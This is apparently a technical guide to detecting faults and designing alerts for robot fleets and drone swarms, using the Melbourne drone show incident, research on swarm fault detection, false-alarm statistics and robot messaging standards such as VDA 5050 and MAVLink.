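Some of these times come from the recording that the ATSB analysed. The copilot said to pause the show 31 seconds after the pilot warned that drones might fall. The pilot gave the first hold command 7 seconds later, and the command that worked came 5 seconds after that. The other times are assumptions, including 5 seconds for the software to rule out a brief gust.

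On these assumptions, the crew would have had 21 seconds to decide, even if they took 5 seconds to notice the alert and their first command failed. That would have been enough for a crew that already knew what to do, but not for one that hesitated as long as the real crew did. An alert that included the cause might well have shortened the decision, and a rule agreed before launch, such as "hold if the wind passes 8 m/s", would have shortened it further.

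A successful hold could have given the crew minutes to plan the landing. Damoda rated the drones for about 26 minutes of hovering at most, and strong wind would have shortened that. The crew would eventually have had to land the drones, with some care. The drones were still close to the launch area, where the wind was weaker than over the water, but many were already out of position. The ATSB considered collisions likely if the whole swarm returned at once, and the pilot had just let some of the client's staff into the closed area to watch.

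A lower threshold would have given little extra warning in flight. The wind readout needed an active drone, and the wind passed the limit within ten seconds of the first reading. Later, over the water, the wind speed rose by about 0.25 m/s every second. At that rate, 20 more seconds of warning would require lowering the threshold by about 5 m/s, to 3 m/s, which would produce alerts in a light breeze.

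The crew had much more time to act before launch. The company's original wind plan set an operational limit of 14 knots, with the wind measured five minutes before the flight. In June 2023 the company raised the limit to 15.3 knots, 0.3 knots below the manufacturer's limit. The crew's last reading, 13 minutes before launch, was 14 knots. Under the old limit, that reading would have left no margin, and stopping then would have meant cancelling a show rather than rescuing 500 drones.

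### Predictive alerts

Some failures can be predicted long before any measured value passes a limit. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for finding them by simulating the rest of the mission. In its example, a team of robots explores several square kilometres after a disaster. The robots can communicate with their supervisors only near a few beacons, so each leaves with a long set of instructions, such as to explore one area, help any disabled robot nearby and meet another robot at a set time.

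The software turns each robot's instructions into a state machine, a model that lists the robot's possible activities and the conditions for moving between them. When a robot returns with new information, the software updates the models and simulates the mission many times, with random failures drawn from estimated probabilities. It estimates the probability of an unwanted event from the share of runs in which the event happens, and alerts the supervisor if that probability crosses a threshold the supervisor has set. Unwanted events can include a missed meeting, a route through a risky area or too many robots exploring the same place.

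*An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, a shorter paper by Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta, gives an example in which a robot may miss a meeting because it stops to rescue another. The probability of missing the meeting ranged from 0 to 41 percent, depending on where and when the other robot broke down. A supervisor could hardly work this out under pressure, but if warned, could send another robot or change the meeting.

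Rare events need a shortcut. In one test, the supervisor forgot to tell a robot to help only those disabled robots that "had not been helped yet". If a rescue failed, the robot would leave, notice the same disabled robot and try again, possibly many times. In 20,000 random simulations, the estimated probability of this loop was 0.00015, equivalent to three runs. Al-Hussaini and colleagues then forced the events that trigger the loop, a nearby breakdown and a failed rescue, to occur in every run, and corrected for how rare those events are:

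P(loop) = P(trigger) × P(loop, given the trigger)

Five hundred such runs gave 0.00013. The same number of ordinary runs would have had about a 7 percent chance of showing the loop even once. The paper reports a saving of at least a factor of 100, but its own figures support a smaller one, because the minimum it gives for confident detection is 14,000 ordinary runs, or 28 times as many.

When the simulations never produce an event, the software can sometimes prove that the event is impossible. It searches the state machine for any path to the event and checks whether the robot could arrive in time at top speed. The proof doesn't use estimated failure rates, but it holds only if the robots follow their instructions and nobody changes those instructions unnoticed.

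The method depends on accurate models and correctly written conditions. Both papers give a formula for detecting that two robots never meet during a period. As printed, it is satisfied if the robots are apart at any moment in that period, so it would also flag robots that meet a minute later. Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, without human supervisors, and left the choice of thresholds to future work. A one-in-7,700 chance of a loop may justify an alert before the robot leaves, when correcting the instruction takes seconds, but probably not in the middle of a mission.

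Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, tested predictions with 60 people who managed a simulated delivery swarm. The prediction was a completion time, shown in a coloured circle in the corner of the screen, which makes it a status display rather than an alert.

### When a swarm needs time to settle

An early alert can also lead an operator to act too early. Researchers have long measured neglect tolerance, the time a person can leave a robot alone before its performance suffers. Swarms of robots that coordinate with each other can have the opposite property, neglect benevolence, in which leaving the swarm alone for a while after a command improves the result.

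In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots in search of targets. When a participant ordered a new direction, each robot's heading was at first off by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its heading to the average of its own heading and its neighbours' headings, until connected robots moved in the same direction. If the participant gave a new command before then, the errors returned.

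In one condition, participants saw the result of a command only after 20 seconds. They gave about 18 commands on average, compared with 28 without the delay, and their swarms stayed better connected. But they found fewer targets, 16.7 instead of 19.9. With the same delay and a display that predicted the robots' positions, they found 18.9, not significantly different from the result without delay. So the experiment supports the idea that waiting helps a swarm stay together, but not that it helps people find more targets.

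*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for the best time to act. In a later experiment, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to approximate that time, and that displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement can help.

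An alert that a swarm has lost its formation could do harm if it appears two seconds after a command, because the operator may send another command before the swarm has settled. The software could delay such alerts for the expected settling time, or show that the swarm is still converging. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating how much time a swarm still needs from the time since the last intervention, how accurately the robots keep their direction and how closely they stay together. The software should not delay alerts about dangers that grow while the operator waits, such as a drone heading for a crowd. The delay is also unnecessary in a show with pre-programmed paths, because the drones do not negotiate a common direction.

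### Should the robots deal with the problem themselves?

If software can detect that the wind is over the limit, one could argue that it should act without involving a human, since people are unreliable in this role. According to HSE's *Control systems*, designers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care in alarms, instructions and training, one in a hundred may be achievable. For a fleet that meets a dangerous condition 50 times a year, these rates mean five failures a year, or at best one every two years.

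Relying on an alert also takes continuing work. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* calls alarms that count as protection against major accidents "highly managed alarms", which need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than others. A simple automatic stop may well be cheaper.

But an automatic response has to be safe in the conditions that trigger it. In Melbourne, neither holding nor returning the whole swarm was safe once the drones were over the water. Even a decision to stay near the launch area would have had to apply to the whole swarm, because if each drone had applied the wind limit to its own reading, some would have left while others stayed, and they could have collided.

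An automatic response also often leaves work for a person. One requirement that Mavridou and colleagues took from an ISO robot safety standard is that after a detected failure, autonomous operation resumes only after a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace. Someone has to know the robot has stopped before they can restart it. In Mavridou and colleagues' analysis of failures, the robot usually detects the problem, the human chooses the response, and both carry it out. To do this, the human needs to know the type and severity of the failure, so a generic error message is not enough.

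A second layer can also catch failures of the first. If the automatic response fails once in a hundred times and the operator once in ten, both fail once in a thousand times, or about once in 20 years for the fleet above. This holds only if the two fail independently and the operator still has time to act after the automatic response fails. If both rely on the same wind estimate, an error in it can make both fail.

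For a known exceedance, it is therefore usually best to let the robots act first and to alert the operator whenever something remains to do or check. A carrier that drives to a free charger needs only a log entry. For the Melbourne swarm, the control station could have held the drones above the launch area when the wind passed 8 m/s and sent the pilot an alert with the wind speed, the limit and the number of drones that had not confirmed the hold. The pilot would then have had minutes rather than seconds to choose how to land the drones.

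## Detecting faults and limiting false alarms

An automatic hold at 8 m/s depends on an accurate wind estimate. Damoda's software infers the wind from the drones' behaviour and displays the highest estimate, so one drone with a damaged propeller might produce a high reading on a calm evening and stop a 500-drone show. Using the average would avoid this but could hide a real gust at the top of the formation.

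Every detector involves a trade-off between misses (faults it fails to report) and false alarms (reports without a fault). Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Designers can reduce both only by giving the detector better information, which can come from the robot itself, its neighbours or a central computer.

### What a robot can detect in itself

The simplest self-check compares a measurement with a fixed limit. A carrier might read its motor temperature every second and send a report if it stays above 80 °C for five seconds. The waiting period filters out single bad readings. A fixed limit works well when one measurement directly indicates the danger.

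Some faults leave every measurement within its limits. For example, a wheel can drag while the motor controller keeps the carrier's speed normal. Software can detect this fault by using a model of the motor to calculate how much current it should draw at that speed and load. The difference between the measured and calculated current is called a residual, and the software treats a persistent residual as a fault. If the motor should draw 4 amperes but draws 6, the residual is 2 amperes, which can reveal a fault even though the motor can safely take 10. The model has to be reasonably accurate, though. If the carrier cannot weigh its load, the software cannot distinguish a heavy pallet from a dragging wheel.

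Self-checks miss any fault that also stops the checking. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, give the examples of a failed power source and a failed onboard computer. Self-checks can also miss a faulty sensor when the check depends on that sensor. For example, if a robot's direction sensor is five degrees off, the robot uses the wrong direction to calculate its position, so the calculated position agrees with the sensor. Detecting the error requires a source that does not share it, such as a satellite position or a marker on the floor.

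### Robots that check one another

*From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a way for robots to notice when another robot has stopped working. Each robot flashes its lights and adjusts its timing to the flashes around it until the whole group flashes together. If one stops flashing, the others treat it as faulty. According to *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, a robot can also stop flashing on purpose to signal a fault it has detected in itself.

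The method needs neither a radio nor a central computer, but it misses every robot that malfunctions while its lights keep working. Tarapore and colleagues describe it as one of the few peer methods demonstrated on real robots, though only for complete failures.

Tarapore and colleagues simulated 20 small robots that compared one another's behaviour. Each robot watched the neighbours within a metre and described each with six yes-or-no features, such as whether it had moved in the last ten seconds or had another robot within 15 centimetres. The robots pooled their descriptions, and software modelled on the immune system then classed common patterns as normal and unusual ones as abnormal. If most of a robot's classifications over nine seconds were abnormal, its neighbours voted on it, and more than five votes decided the result.

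The results depended heavily on the fault. When all robots had the same task, the swarm identified a robot with a dead motor or certain proximity sensor faults 89 percent of the time on average. It identified robots whose proximity sensors always read zero 55 percent of the time, and those with random errors in the sensor that measures the distance and direction of other robots 32 percent of the time. In a foraging task, the swarm detected these random errors only 1 percent of the time, because the robots did not use that sensor while exploring or returning to base and the fault had no visible effect. In other cases, healthy robots masked the fault by moving out of the faulty robot's way. Such a fault may be harmless for the moment, but it can become dangerous when the robot changes task.

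When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm correctly classed them as normal 97 to 99 percent of the time. At the same rates, a fleet of 500 would wrongly class between 5 and 15 healthy robots as abnormal at any moment. Some of the false alarms concerned healthy robots that were behaving unusually because they had taken longer than the others to find the flock.

Comparing robots with one another is also a poor way to detect faults that most of them share. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, notes that methods that learn normal behaviour from the swarm cannot easily detect faults that affect a majority, such as those with an external cause. In Melbourne, a drone leaning steeply into the wind would have looked normal among hundreds of others doing the same.

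Gradual wear is hard to detect for a similar reason, because all the robots wear at once and so does the standard they are compared against. O'Keeffe simulated ten robots on a foraging task and judged that a robot should go for maintenance when a motor had declined to 75 percent of its original condition. When one robot was wearing and the rest were healthy, the software typically detected the fault at 40 to 60 percent, with a median false-alarm rate of zero. This was later than intended, but robots did not get stuck until about 30 percent, so they could still have driven back for repair.

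Intermittent faults are harder still. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, simulated a formation in which each robot compares position data received along a main path and a backup path. With one faulty source and little noise, when faults occurred 1 percent of the time, the method detected only about 27 percent of them and had a false-alarm rate of 33 percent. Detection rose above 75 percent and false alarms fell below 10 percent only when faults occurred about 35 percent of the time. A central computer with access to all the data did 10 to 30 percentage points better when faults were rare.

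### When a partly working robot does more harm than a dead one

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield found that a robot that had lost only its motors caused more trouble than one that had failed completely. They tested a group of ten real robots that travelled together towards an infrared beacon. To stay together, each robot regularly turned towards the infrared flashes of the others. The researchers made one or two robots fail and measured how long the rest took to get away from them.

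| Failure | Mean time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (the time to pass a point without being slowed) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors and live signals | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors and live signals | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Robots drive around a dead robot as they would any other obstacle. But a robot that cannot move and still flashes keeps attracting its neighbours, which holds the group back. Sometimes healthy robots stayed behind, circling it.

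A failed robot holds back a larger swarm for longer. In this experiment's design, the diameter of a swarm of N robots grows with √N and its speed falls with √N. The time the swarm takes to leave a failed robot behind is half its diameter divided by its speed, so that time grows in proportion to N. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated it at 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm, or almost an hour for a swarm of 40. If each robot fails once in eight hours on average, between four and five of the 40 will fail during that hour. The model assumes that the swarm can cope with four failures, so the swarm's reliability is only about 50 percent, although this extrapolates from experiments with ten robots.

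Alerts triggered by missing signals will not catch such a robot, because it flashes on time and would also send its heartbeats on time. Software has to compare commands with movement and report a robot that has not moved ten seconds after being told to drive. The best automatic response may be to switch off the robot's signals, which turns the partial failure into a complete one. In the experiment, this would have saved the swarm about eight minutes.

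### Comparing the team with its plan

A central monitor receives reports from all the robots and compares them with what the robots should be doing. For a drone show, it subtracts each drone's planned position from its reported one. For warehouse carriers without fixed paths, the monitor can check whether each has reached its next stop by the expected time, whether any has entered a closed zone and whether two have claimed the same stretch of aisle.

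A central monitor can also detect when a robot's software stops responding. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots whose management software detects a crashed control process through a regular check or when a message to the robot fails to arrive. In one run, robot 20 lost the link to a motion sensor in its base at 11:24 and resumed work at 11:37 after an 11-minute restart, while the other robots carried on.

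The main advantage of monitoring the whole team is catching failures that exist only in the relations between its members. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, collected dozens of failures from simulated battlefield helicopters and robot soccer players. In one, a scout and two attack helicopters were to fly to a waypoint, where the attackers would land and wait while the scout continued. One attacker's sensor missed the waypoint, so that helicopter flew on with the scout. In another, the scout called the attackers forward, but one did not receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely.

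Neither helicopter could have found the fault by checking itself, because each was correctly carrying out the plan it had. Flying on and waiting are both normal, but it was abnormal for one attacker to be flying while the other had landed. At least 30 percent of the reported failures involved a broken relation of this kind. The software detected none of them, although human observers usually noticed them quickly.

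The helicopters could not rely on constant radio contact, so Kaminka and Tambe's monitor detects such failures by inferring each helicopter's plan from its visible behaviour. This inference is uncertain, since a helicopter flying straight ahead may be following any of several plans. If a central monitor raises an alarm only when no common plan fits what it observes, it raises no false alarms but misses some failures. If it raises an alarm whenever a disagreement is possible, it catches every failure but also raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe showed that a simpler arrangement, in which the team members themselves monitor certain key teammates, can avoid both errors. Each member knows its own plan, which removes some of the uncertainty. The result applies only to disagreements about the team's plan.

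In *High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection*, Salanova, Roche and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise when a team of robots is departing from its mission. They generated thousands of simulated missions, some with errors such as visiting places in the wrong order or entering a forbidden zone, and the network classed each team's movements as normal or abnormal. It was right in 91.3 percent of cases for inefficient execution, 88.3 percent for core mission violations and 66.8 percent for anomalies involving constraints.

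A central monitor that compares drones' reported positions with the plan depends on the accuracy of those reports. If a drone's satellite positioning is off by five metres, its reported position can match the plan while the drone is five metres away. The monitor also cannot detect errors in the plan itself. In Orlando, the software had assigned drones to the wrong paths, and a drone that followed such a path perfectly would have passed the comparison.

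No single check covers all the faults that a fleet is likely to have:

| Fault | Self-check | Flashing | Peer comparison | Central monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lost | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the robot should be moving | Detects it if missing reports count as a fault |
| Motors dead, signals live | Detects it if the robot measures its own movement | Misses it, unless the robot stops flashing on purpose | Detects it | Detects it |
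| Direction sensor slightly off | Usually misses it | Misses it | Detects it only once the robot behaves oddly | Misses it if reported positions depend on the same sensor |
| Wind pushing the whole swarm | Detects it if the robot estimates wind | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Two carriers waiting for each other | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Detects it |

Self-checks plus a central monitor are a practical combination for most fleets. Peer checks are most useful where robots regularly lose contact with the control station.

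### Detectors for robots with learned behaviour

Many newer robots have no planned path to compare with. Instead, a neural network, which roboticists call a policy, computes their next movements from camera images. These robots can fail even when no part is broken, for instance by repeatedly grasping at a cup and missing it.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel with two parts. The faster part checks for erratic behaviour. The policy predicts a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then predicts again, so consecutive predictions overlap. If the robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left, both predictions should show that. Sentinel measures how much they differ, adds up the differences over the attempt, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The designers set the threshold using a set of successful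 attempts, so that few of them would have triggered an alarm.

This part misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing. To catch such failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about images. The model receives the video so far and a description of the task, and judges whether the robot is making progress. This check takes longer, but a stalled robot is usually less urgent than one moving erratically. Together, the two parts detected over 97 percent of failures in simulated and real tests. The experiments date from 2024, and current vision-language models would probably do better.

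A newer approach monitors signals inside the policy's network. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a test at a stove in which the best of these monitors caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt. It raised a false alarm in one of the eight successful attempts. With so few attempts, the true false-alarm rate could be from under 1 percent to about 50 percent.

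A monitor can predict failures well and still not be worth obeying. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this in simulation with two policies that control a robot arm. They assumed that stopping and resetting the arm costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt. For the policy that failed in 13.7 percent of attempts, the calculation for a perfect detector goes roughly as follows:

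- There are 0.159 failures for every success (0.137 ÷ 0.863).
- Stopping a failed attempt at once saves about 0.23 of the cost of a reset, because failed attempts otherwise run until time is up.
- A false alarm costs about 1.2 resets, because the robot has to start a good attempt again.

The detector breaks even if it raises false alarms in 0.159 × 0.23 ÷ 1.2, or about 3 percent, of successful attempts. Across both policies, the break-even rate was between 2.0 and 3.3 percent. Real detectors have lower break-even rates because they take time to detect a failure. One that counted how long the arm had gone without progress caught 88 percent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. This delay lowered its break-even rate to 1 percent. The researchers had tuned it for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but its actual rate was 7.25 percent. Another detector that they had tuned for 5 percent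 had a rate of 26.5 percent on new attempts.

In the two main tests, no real detector lowered costs compared with never intervening, though one did in some tests with a weakened policy that failed more often. The added cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when an alarm made the arm let go, back off and try again instead of resetting. These figures are for a robot arm, where errors waste time. A missed failure would do far more harm on a drone that might hit somebody, but a fleet's designers can put their own costs into the same formula.

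The experiment also shows that a benchmark score can easily overstate how useful a detector is. All 262 failures were attempts that ran out of time, so a timer alone could perfectly separate failures from successes. Purchasers should check whether a detector's score is based on warnings given early enough to act on.

### Turning many small errors into one group alert

A central monitor can also detect faults from errors that mean little individually. In Melbourne, the control station displayed the errors of 85 drones as separate minor problems. A few position errors are normal in a large swarm, so the software needs a threshold for how many could plausibly occur by chance.

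Suppose each of 500 drones has a 1 percent chance of showing a position error at any given check, even when nothing is wrong. The expected number of errors is 500 × 0.01 = 5, and the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.2. Eighty-five errors would be 36 standard deviations above the average. This is practically impossible by chance, so the errors almost certainly share a cause.

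To find a threshold, designers first decide how many false group alerts they can accept. Suppose the software checks once a second during a ten-minute show, and the company accepts one false group alert in 1,000 shows. That makes 600,000 checks, so the chance of a false alert at each check must be below 1 in 600,000. The chance of k or more errors is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(500, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 500

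where C(500, i) is the number of ways to choose i drones out of 500.

| Alert when this many drones show errors | Chance at each check | Checks that trigger it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 32 | About 19 in every show |
| 15 | 1 in 4,900 | One in 8 shows |
| 18 | 1 in 220,000 | One in 360 shows |
| 19 | 1 in 860,000 | One in 1,400 shows |

The lowest threshold that meets the target is therefore 19. According to the ATSB's second count, 45 of the Melbourne drones had errors 15 seconds after the first take-off, so a group alert could have appeared by then, well before the swarm moved over the water.

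The calculation assumes that the drones' errors are independent, meaning that an error in one drone doesn't make an error in another more likely. This is never quite true outdoors. A light breeze might harmlessly raise every drone's chance of an error from 1 to 3 percent, but the expected number of errors would then be 15, and nearly one check in five would reach the threshold of 19. The errors would indeed share a cause, but the pilot would consider the alert a false alarm. Designers should set the threshold above the error counts recorded at normal shows in different weather, and there is room to do so, since a threshold of 40 would still have caught the Melbourne incident.

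A count for the whole swarm can also miss a local problem, such as a gust that hits only the top of the formation. If the software also counts errors in each of ten blocks of 50 drones, the same target of one false alert in 1,000 shows gives a threshold of 8 errors per block. That many errors across the whole swarm would not indicate a problem, but among 50 neighbouring drones they probably have a common cause.

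### Why most alerts can be false even with a good detector

Suppose that software checks each of 100 robots once a minute. It wrongly reports a fault in 0.1 percent of checks on healthy robots, and it detects 95 percent of real faults. One real fault occurs per hour. This sounds like an excellent detector, but the operator sees something different:

- The software makes 100 × 60 = 6,000 checks an hour.
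- At 0.1 percent, these produce 6 false alarms.
- The one real fault produces 0.95 alerts on average.
- The share of alerts that are real is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 6), or about 14 percent.

Six out of seven alerts are therefore false, because healthy robots are much more common than faulty ones. The share of false alerts rises as robots become more reliable. With one real fault a day instead of one an hour, fewer than 1 percent of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real at the original fault rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.016 percent per check.

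For this reason, accuracy figures from tests are a poor guide to performance in a real fleet unless faults are about as common in the test as in the fleet. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) reports a detector with a precision of 73.8 percent, meaning about three in four of its alarms were real. But 96 of the 467 test images, or one in five, showed an anomaly. The figures imply about 28 false alarms among the 371 normal images, a rate of 7.5 percent. If only one image in 100 showed an anomaly, just 10 percent of the alarms would be real. The detector examines 15 images a second, so with a false alarm rate of 7.5 percent it would wrongly flag about one image every second of normal operation.

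Salanova and colleagues used equal numbers of normal and abnormal missions. If their classifier's 88.3 percent accuracy holds for both kinds of mission and one mission in 100 is abnormal, only about 7 percent of its alarms would be real.

### Asking for a second detection

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alert only when two checks in a row detect the same fault. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false detections in a row is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The table compares alert rules for the fleet of 100 robots, assuming a real fault persists and each check has a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

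| Rule | False alarms | Real faults found in the checks the rule uses | Share of alerts that are real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 6 an hour | 95% | 14% | None |
| Two in a row, independent errors | One a week | 90% | 99% | At least 1 minute |
| Two out of three, independent errors | Two a week | 99% | 99% | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Two in a row, but half of false detections repeat | 3 an hour | 90% | 23% | At least 1 minute |

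The calculated improvement is huge, but it depends on the errors being independent, and often they are not. If dust on a sensor causes a false detection at 10:00, the dust will probably still be there at 10:01. If half of all false detections repeat for such reasons, as in the last row, most of the benefit disappears. A second check with a different sensor, such as a camera after a motor reading, is more useful than repeating the same check.

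The other drawback is the delay. A minute does not matter for a carrier with a worn bearing, but the response time budget in Melbourne was only about 38 seconds. The software can shorten the delay by checking again immediately after a first detection instead of a minute later, but two measurements a second apart are more likely to share an error. Tarapore and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulated swarm, where a longer observation period always reduced false alarms and delayed detection. They recommend a long period where responding to a fault is expensive and waiting is safe, and a short one where a fault could be catastrophic.

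For severe hazards, the software can avoid choosing between a fast response and fewer false alarms. It can immediately take a reversible action that causes little disruption, then alert the operator once the hazard is confirmed. For example, a carrier could slow down at the first sign of brake trouble and call for help at a second sign. This only works if the robots can slow down safely and do not do so constantly.

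### How people respond to false and missed alarms

People who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Researchers who study warnings distinguish two kinds of trust that an imperfect alarm can damage. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it does not. In principle, false alarms reduce compliance and missed problems reduce reliance.

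Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a task while alarms sounded that were real 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real. Most of the others responded to nearly all or nearly none. If operators did the same with the 100 robots above, they would ignore about six alerts in seven, and the real one would usually be among those ignored. However, the experiment did not test alarms that were real so rarely, and its participants had less at stake than an operator with people near the robots.

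*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two simulations that are closer to robot fleets. Groups of 32 and 24 people, including some licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an alerting system. When the alerting system was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures. Misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, presumably because people spent more time checking the gauges themselves.

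The two effects are not fully separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to misses reduced only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more, plausibly because people notice every false alarm but may never learn of a miss.

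The evidence is less clear for several robots. In *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen and Barnes (2012) had people manage a team of simulated ground robots with a software assistant that was 60 or 90 percent reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The type of error affected performance on tasks that required looking around the screen, such as finding targets and editing routes. People's spatial ability and gaming experience also affected performance, so designers should not expect one setting to suit every operator.

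Some false alarms appear to be tolerable. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined the results of 20 studies and found that an aid helped people as long as it was right at least about 70 percent of the time. Below that, they did better without it. This figure covers all of the aid's judgments, so it should not be applied to the share of alerts that are real. The detector for the 100 robots is right in 99.9 percent of its checks on healthy robots, yet most of its alerts are false.

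The best evidence from real work comes from air traffic control. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting courses. Forty-five percent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored real ones or reacted more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

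This is reassuring only for operators who work like the controllers, who watch the traffic continuously and can judge from the radar whether an alert is real. An operator who manages 100 robots by exception has to open a camera view or call up data for each alert. If that takes 30 seconds, six false alarms an hour take up three minutes, which most operators could probably accept for a hazard that might injure someone. With 1,000 robots and the same detector, there would be 60 false alarms an hour, and dismissing them would take half of the operator's time.

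## Sending status messages and noticing when they stop

After a detector finds a fault, its report has to get from the robot to the operator's screen. The report usually passes through several programs, often made by different companies, and any of them can drop or change it. The control station also has to detect when a robot stops reporting.

### Three formats in use

VDA 5050 is an open standard for messages between mobile robots, such as warehouse carriers, and the fleet control software that assigns their work. The German car industry association VDA develops it with the engineering association VDMA. Under the current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), each robot sends a state message when something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The message lists all the robot's active errors. It goes to a broker, a server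 that forwards messages to the programs subscribed to them.

MAVLink is a message format for drones. On radio links, drones typically send a heartbeat message once a second, and the receiver treats a drone as disconnected after four or five missed heartbeats, according to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*. Drones have long sent warnings as status texts, which hold 50 bytes of text and a severity level. Docs.rs' *Struct mavlink::common::STATUSTEXT_DATA* advises programmers to use status texts only for important messages because they take up a lot of bandwidth.

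ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software for building robots, and its diagnostics mainly describe the parts of a single robot. In Open Robotics' *Diagnostic System for Robots Running ROS*, each hardware component reports OK, warning or error, by default once a second. ROS's *DiagnosticStatus* adds a fourth level, stale, for a component whose reports have stopped arriving. A program called the aggregator sorts the reports into groups, such as all the motors. The fleet's builder has to forward the result to the control station.

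| | VDA 5050 | MAVLink | ROS 2 diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular message | State, on every relevant change and at least every 30 s | Heartbeat, typically every second | Status of each component, every second by default |
| Severity levels | Warning, urgent, critical, fatal | Eight, from emergency to debug | OK, warning, error, stale |
| Sign that reports have stopped | The broker's notice of a broken connection, or no state message for over 30 s | Missing heartbeats | Stale |

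### One message on its way to the screen

Suppose that carrier 117, whose worn brakes need 1.4 metres to stop it, now has software that calculates the stopping distance. The carrier stops and sends this VDA 5050 state message, cut down to the relevant fields:

```
{
  "headerId": 48213,
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T10:42:07.310Z",
  "serialNumber": "117",
  "driving": false,
  "errors": [{
    "errorType": "STOPPING_DISTANCE_EXCEEDED",
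    "errorLevel": "FATAL",
    "errorDescription": "Needs 1.4 m to stop, limit 1.0 m",
    "errorHint": "Take carrier out of service"
  }]
}
```

VDA 5050 has no predefined error type for brakes, so the manufacturer has added its own, as the standard allows. "Fatal" means the carrier can neither continue its order nor accept a new one.

1. The new entry in the error list triggers a state message at once.
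2. The carrier sends the message over Wi-Fi to the broker. State messages travel on a best-effort basis, so this one may never arrive if the connection drops. The next one will repeat the error, because every state message lists all active errors.
3. The broker forwards the message to fleet control, where a table assigns each error type to an alert, a status display or a log entry.
4. The control station shows a banner: "Carrier 117 has stopped in aisle 14. It needs 1.4 m to stop (limit 1.0 m). Take it out of service." Fleet control has worked out the aisle from the carrier's position.

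### Where reports get lost between programs

The third step fails if the table has no entry for STOPPING_DISTANCE_EXCEEDED, which can easily happen when a manufacturer adds an error code in an update. According to ROS's *The diagnostic_aggregator package*, ROS 2 puts reports that match no configured group into a group called "Other" and by default does not treat them as errors. MAVLink's newer event messages contain a number instead of text. A control station looks up the number in a separate file, and MAVLink's *Events Interface* allows it to discard events if it does not have the file.

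Even a change of spelling can break the mapping. Version 3 of VDA 5050 changed the code for a lost connection from version 2's CONNECTIONBROKEN to CONNECTION_BROKEN. Coaty's *Connection*, the documentation of a software library for version 3.0, still gives the old spelling. A program that looks for the wrong spelling would ignore every notice of a lost connection. The safest default is to raise an alert for any unknown code that the robot rates as needing attention, and to show the code as received.

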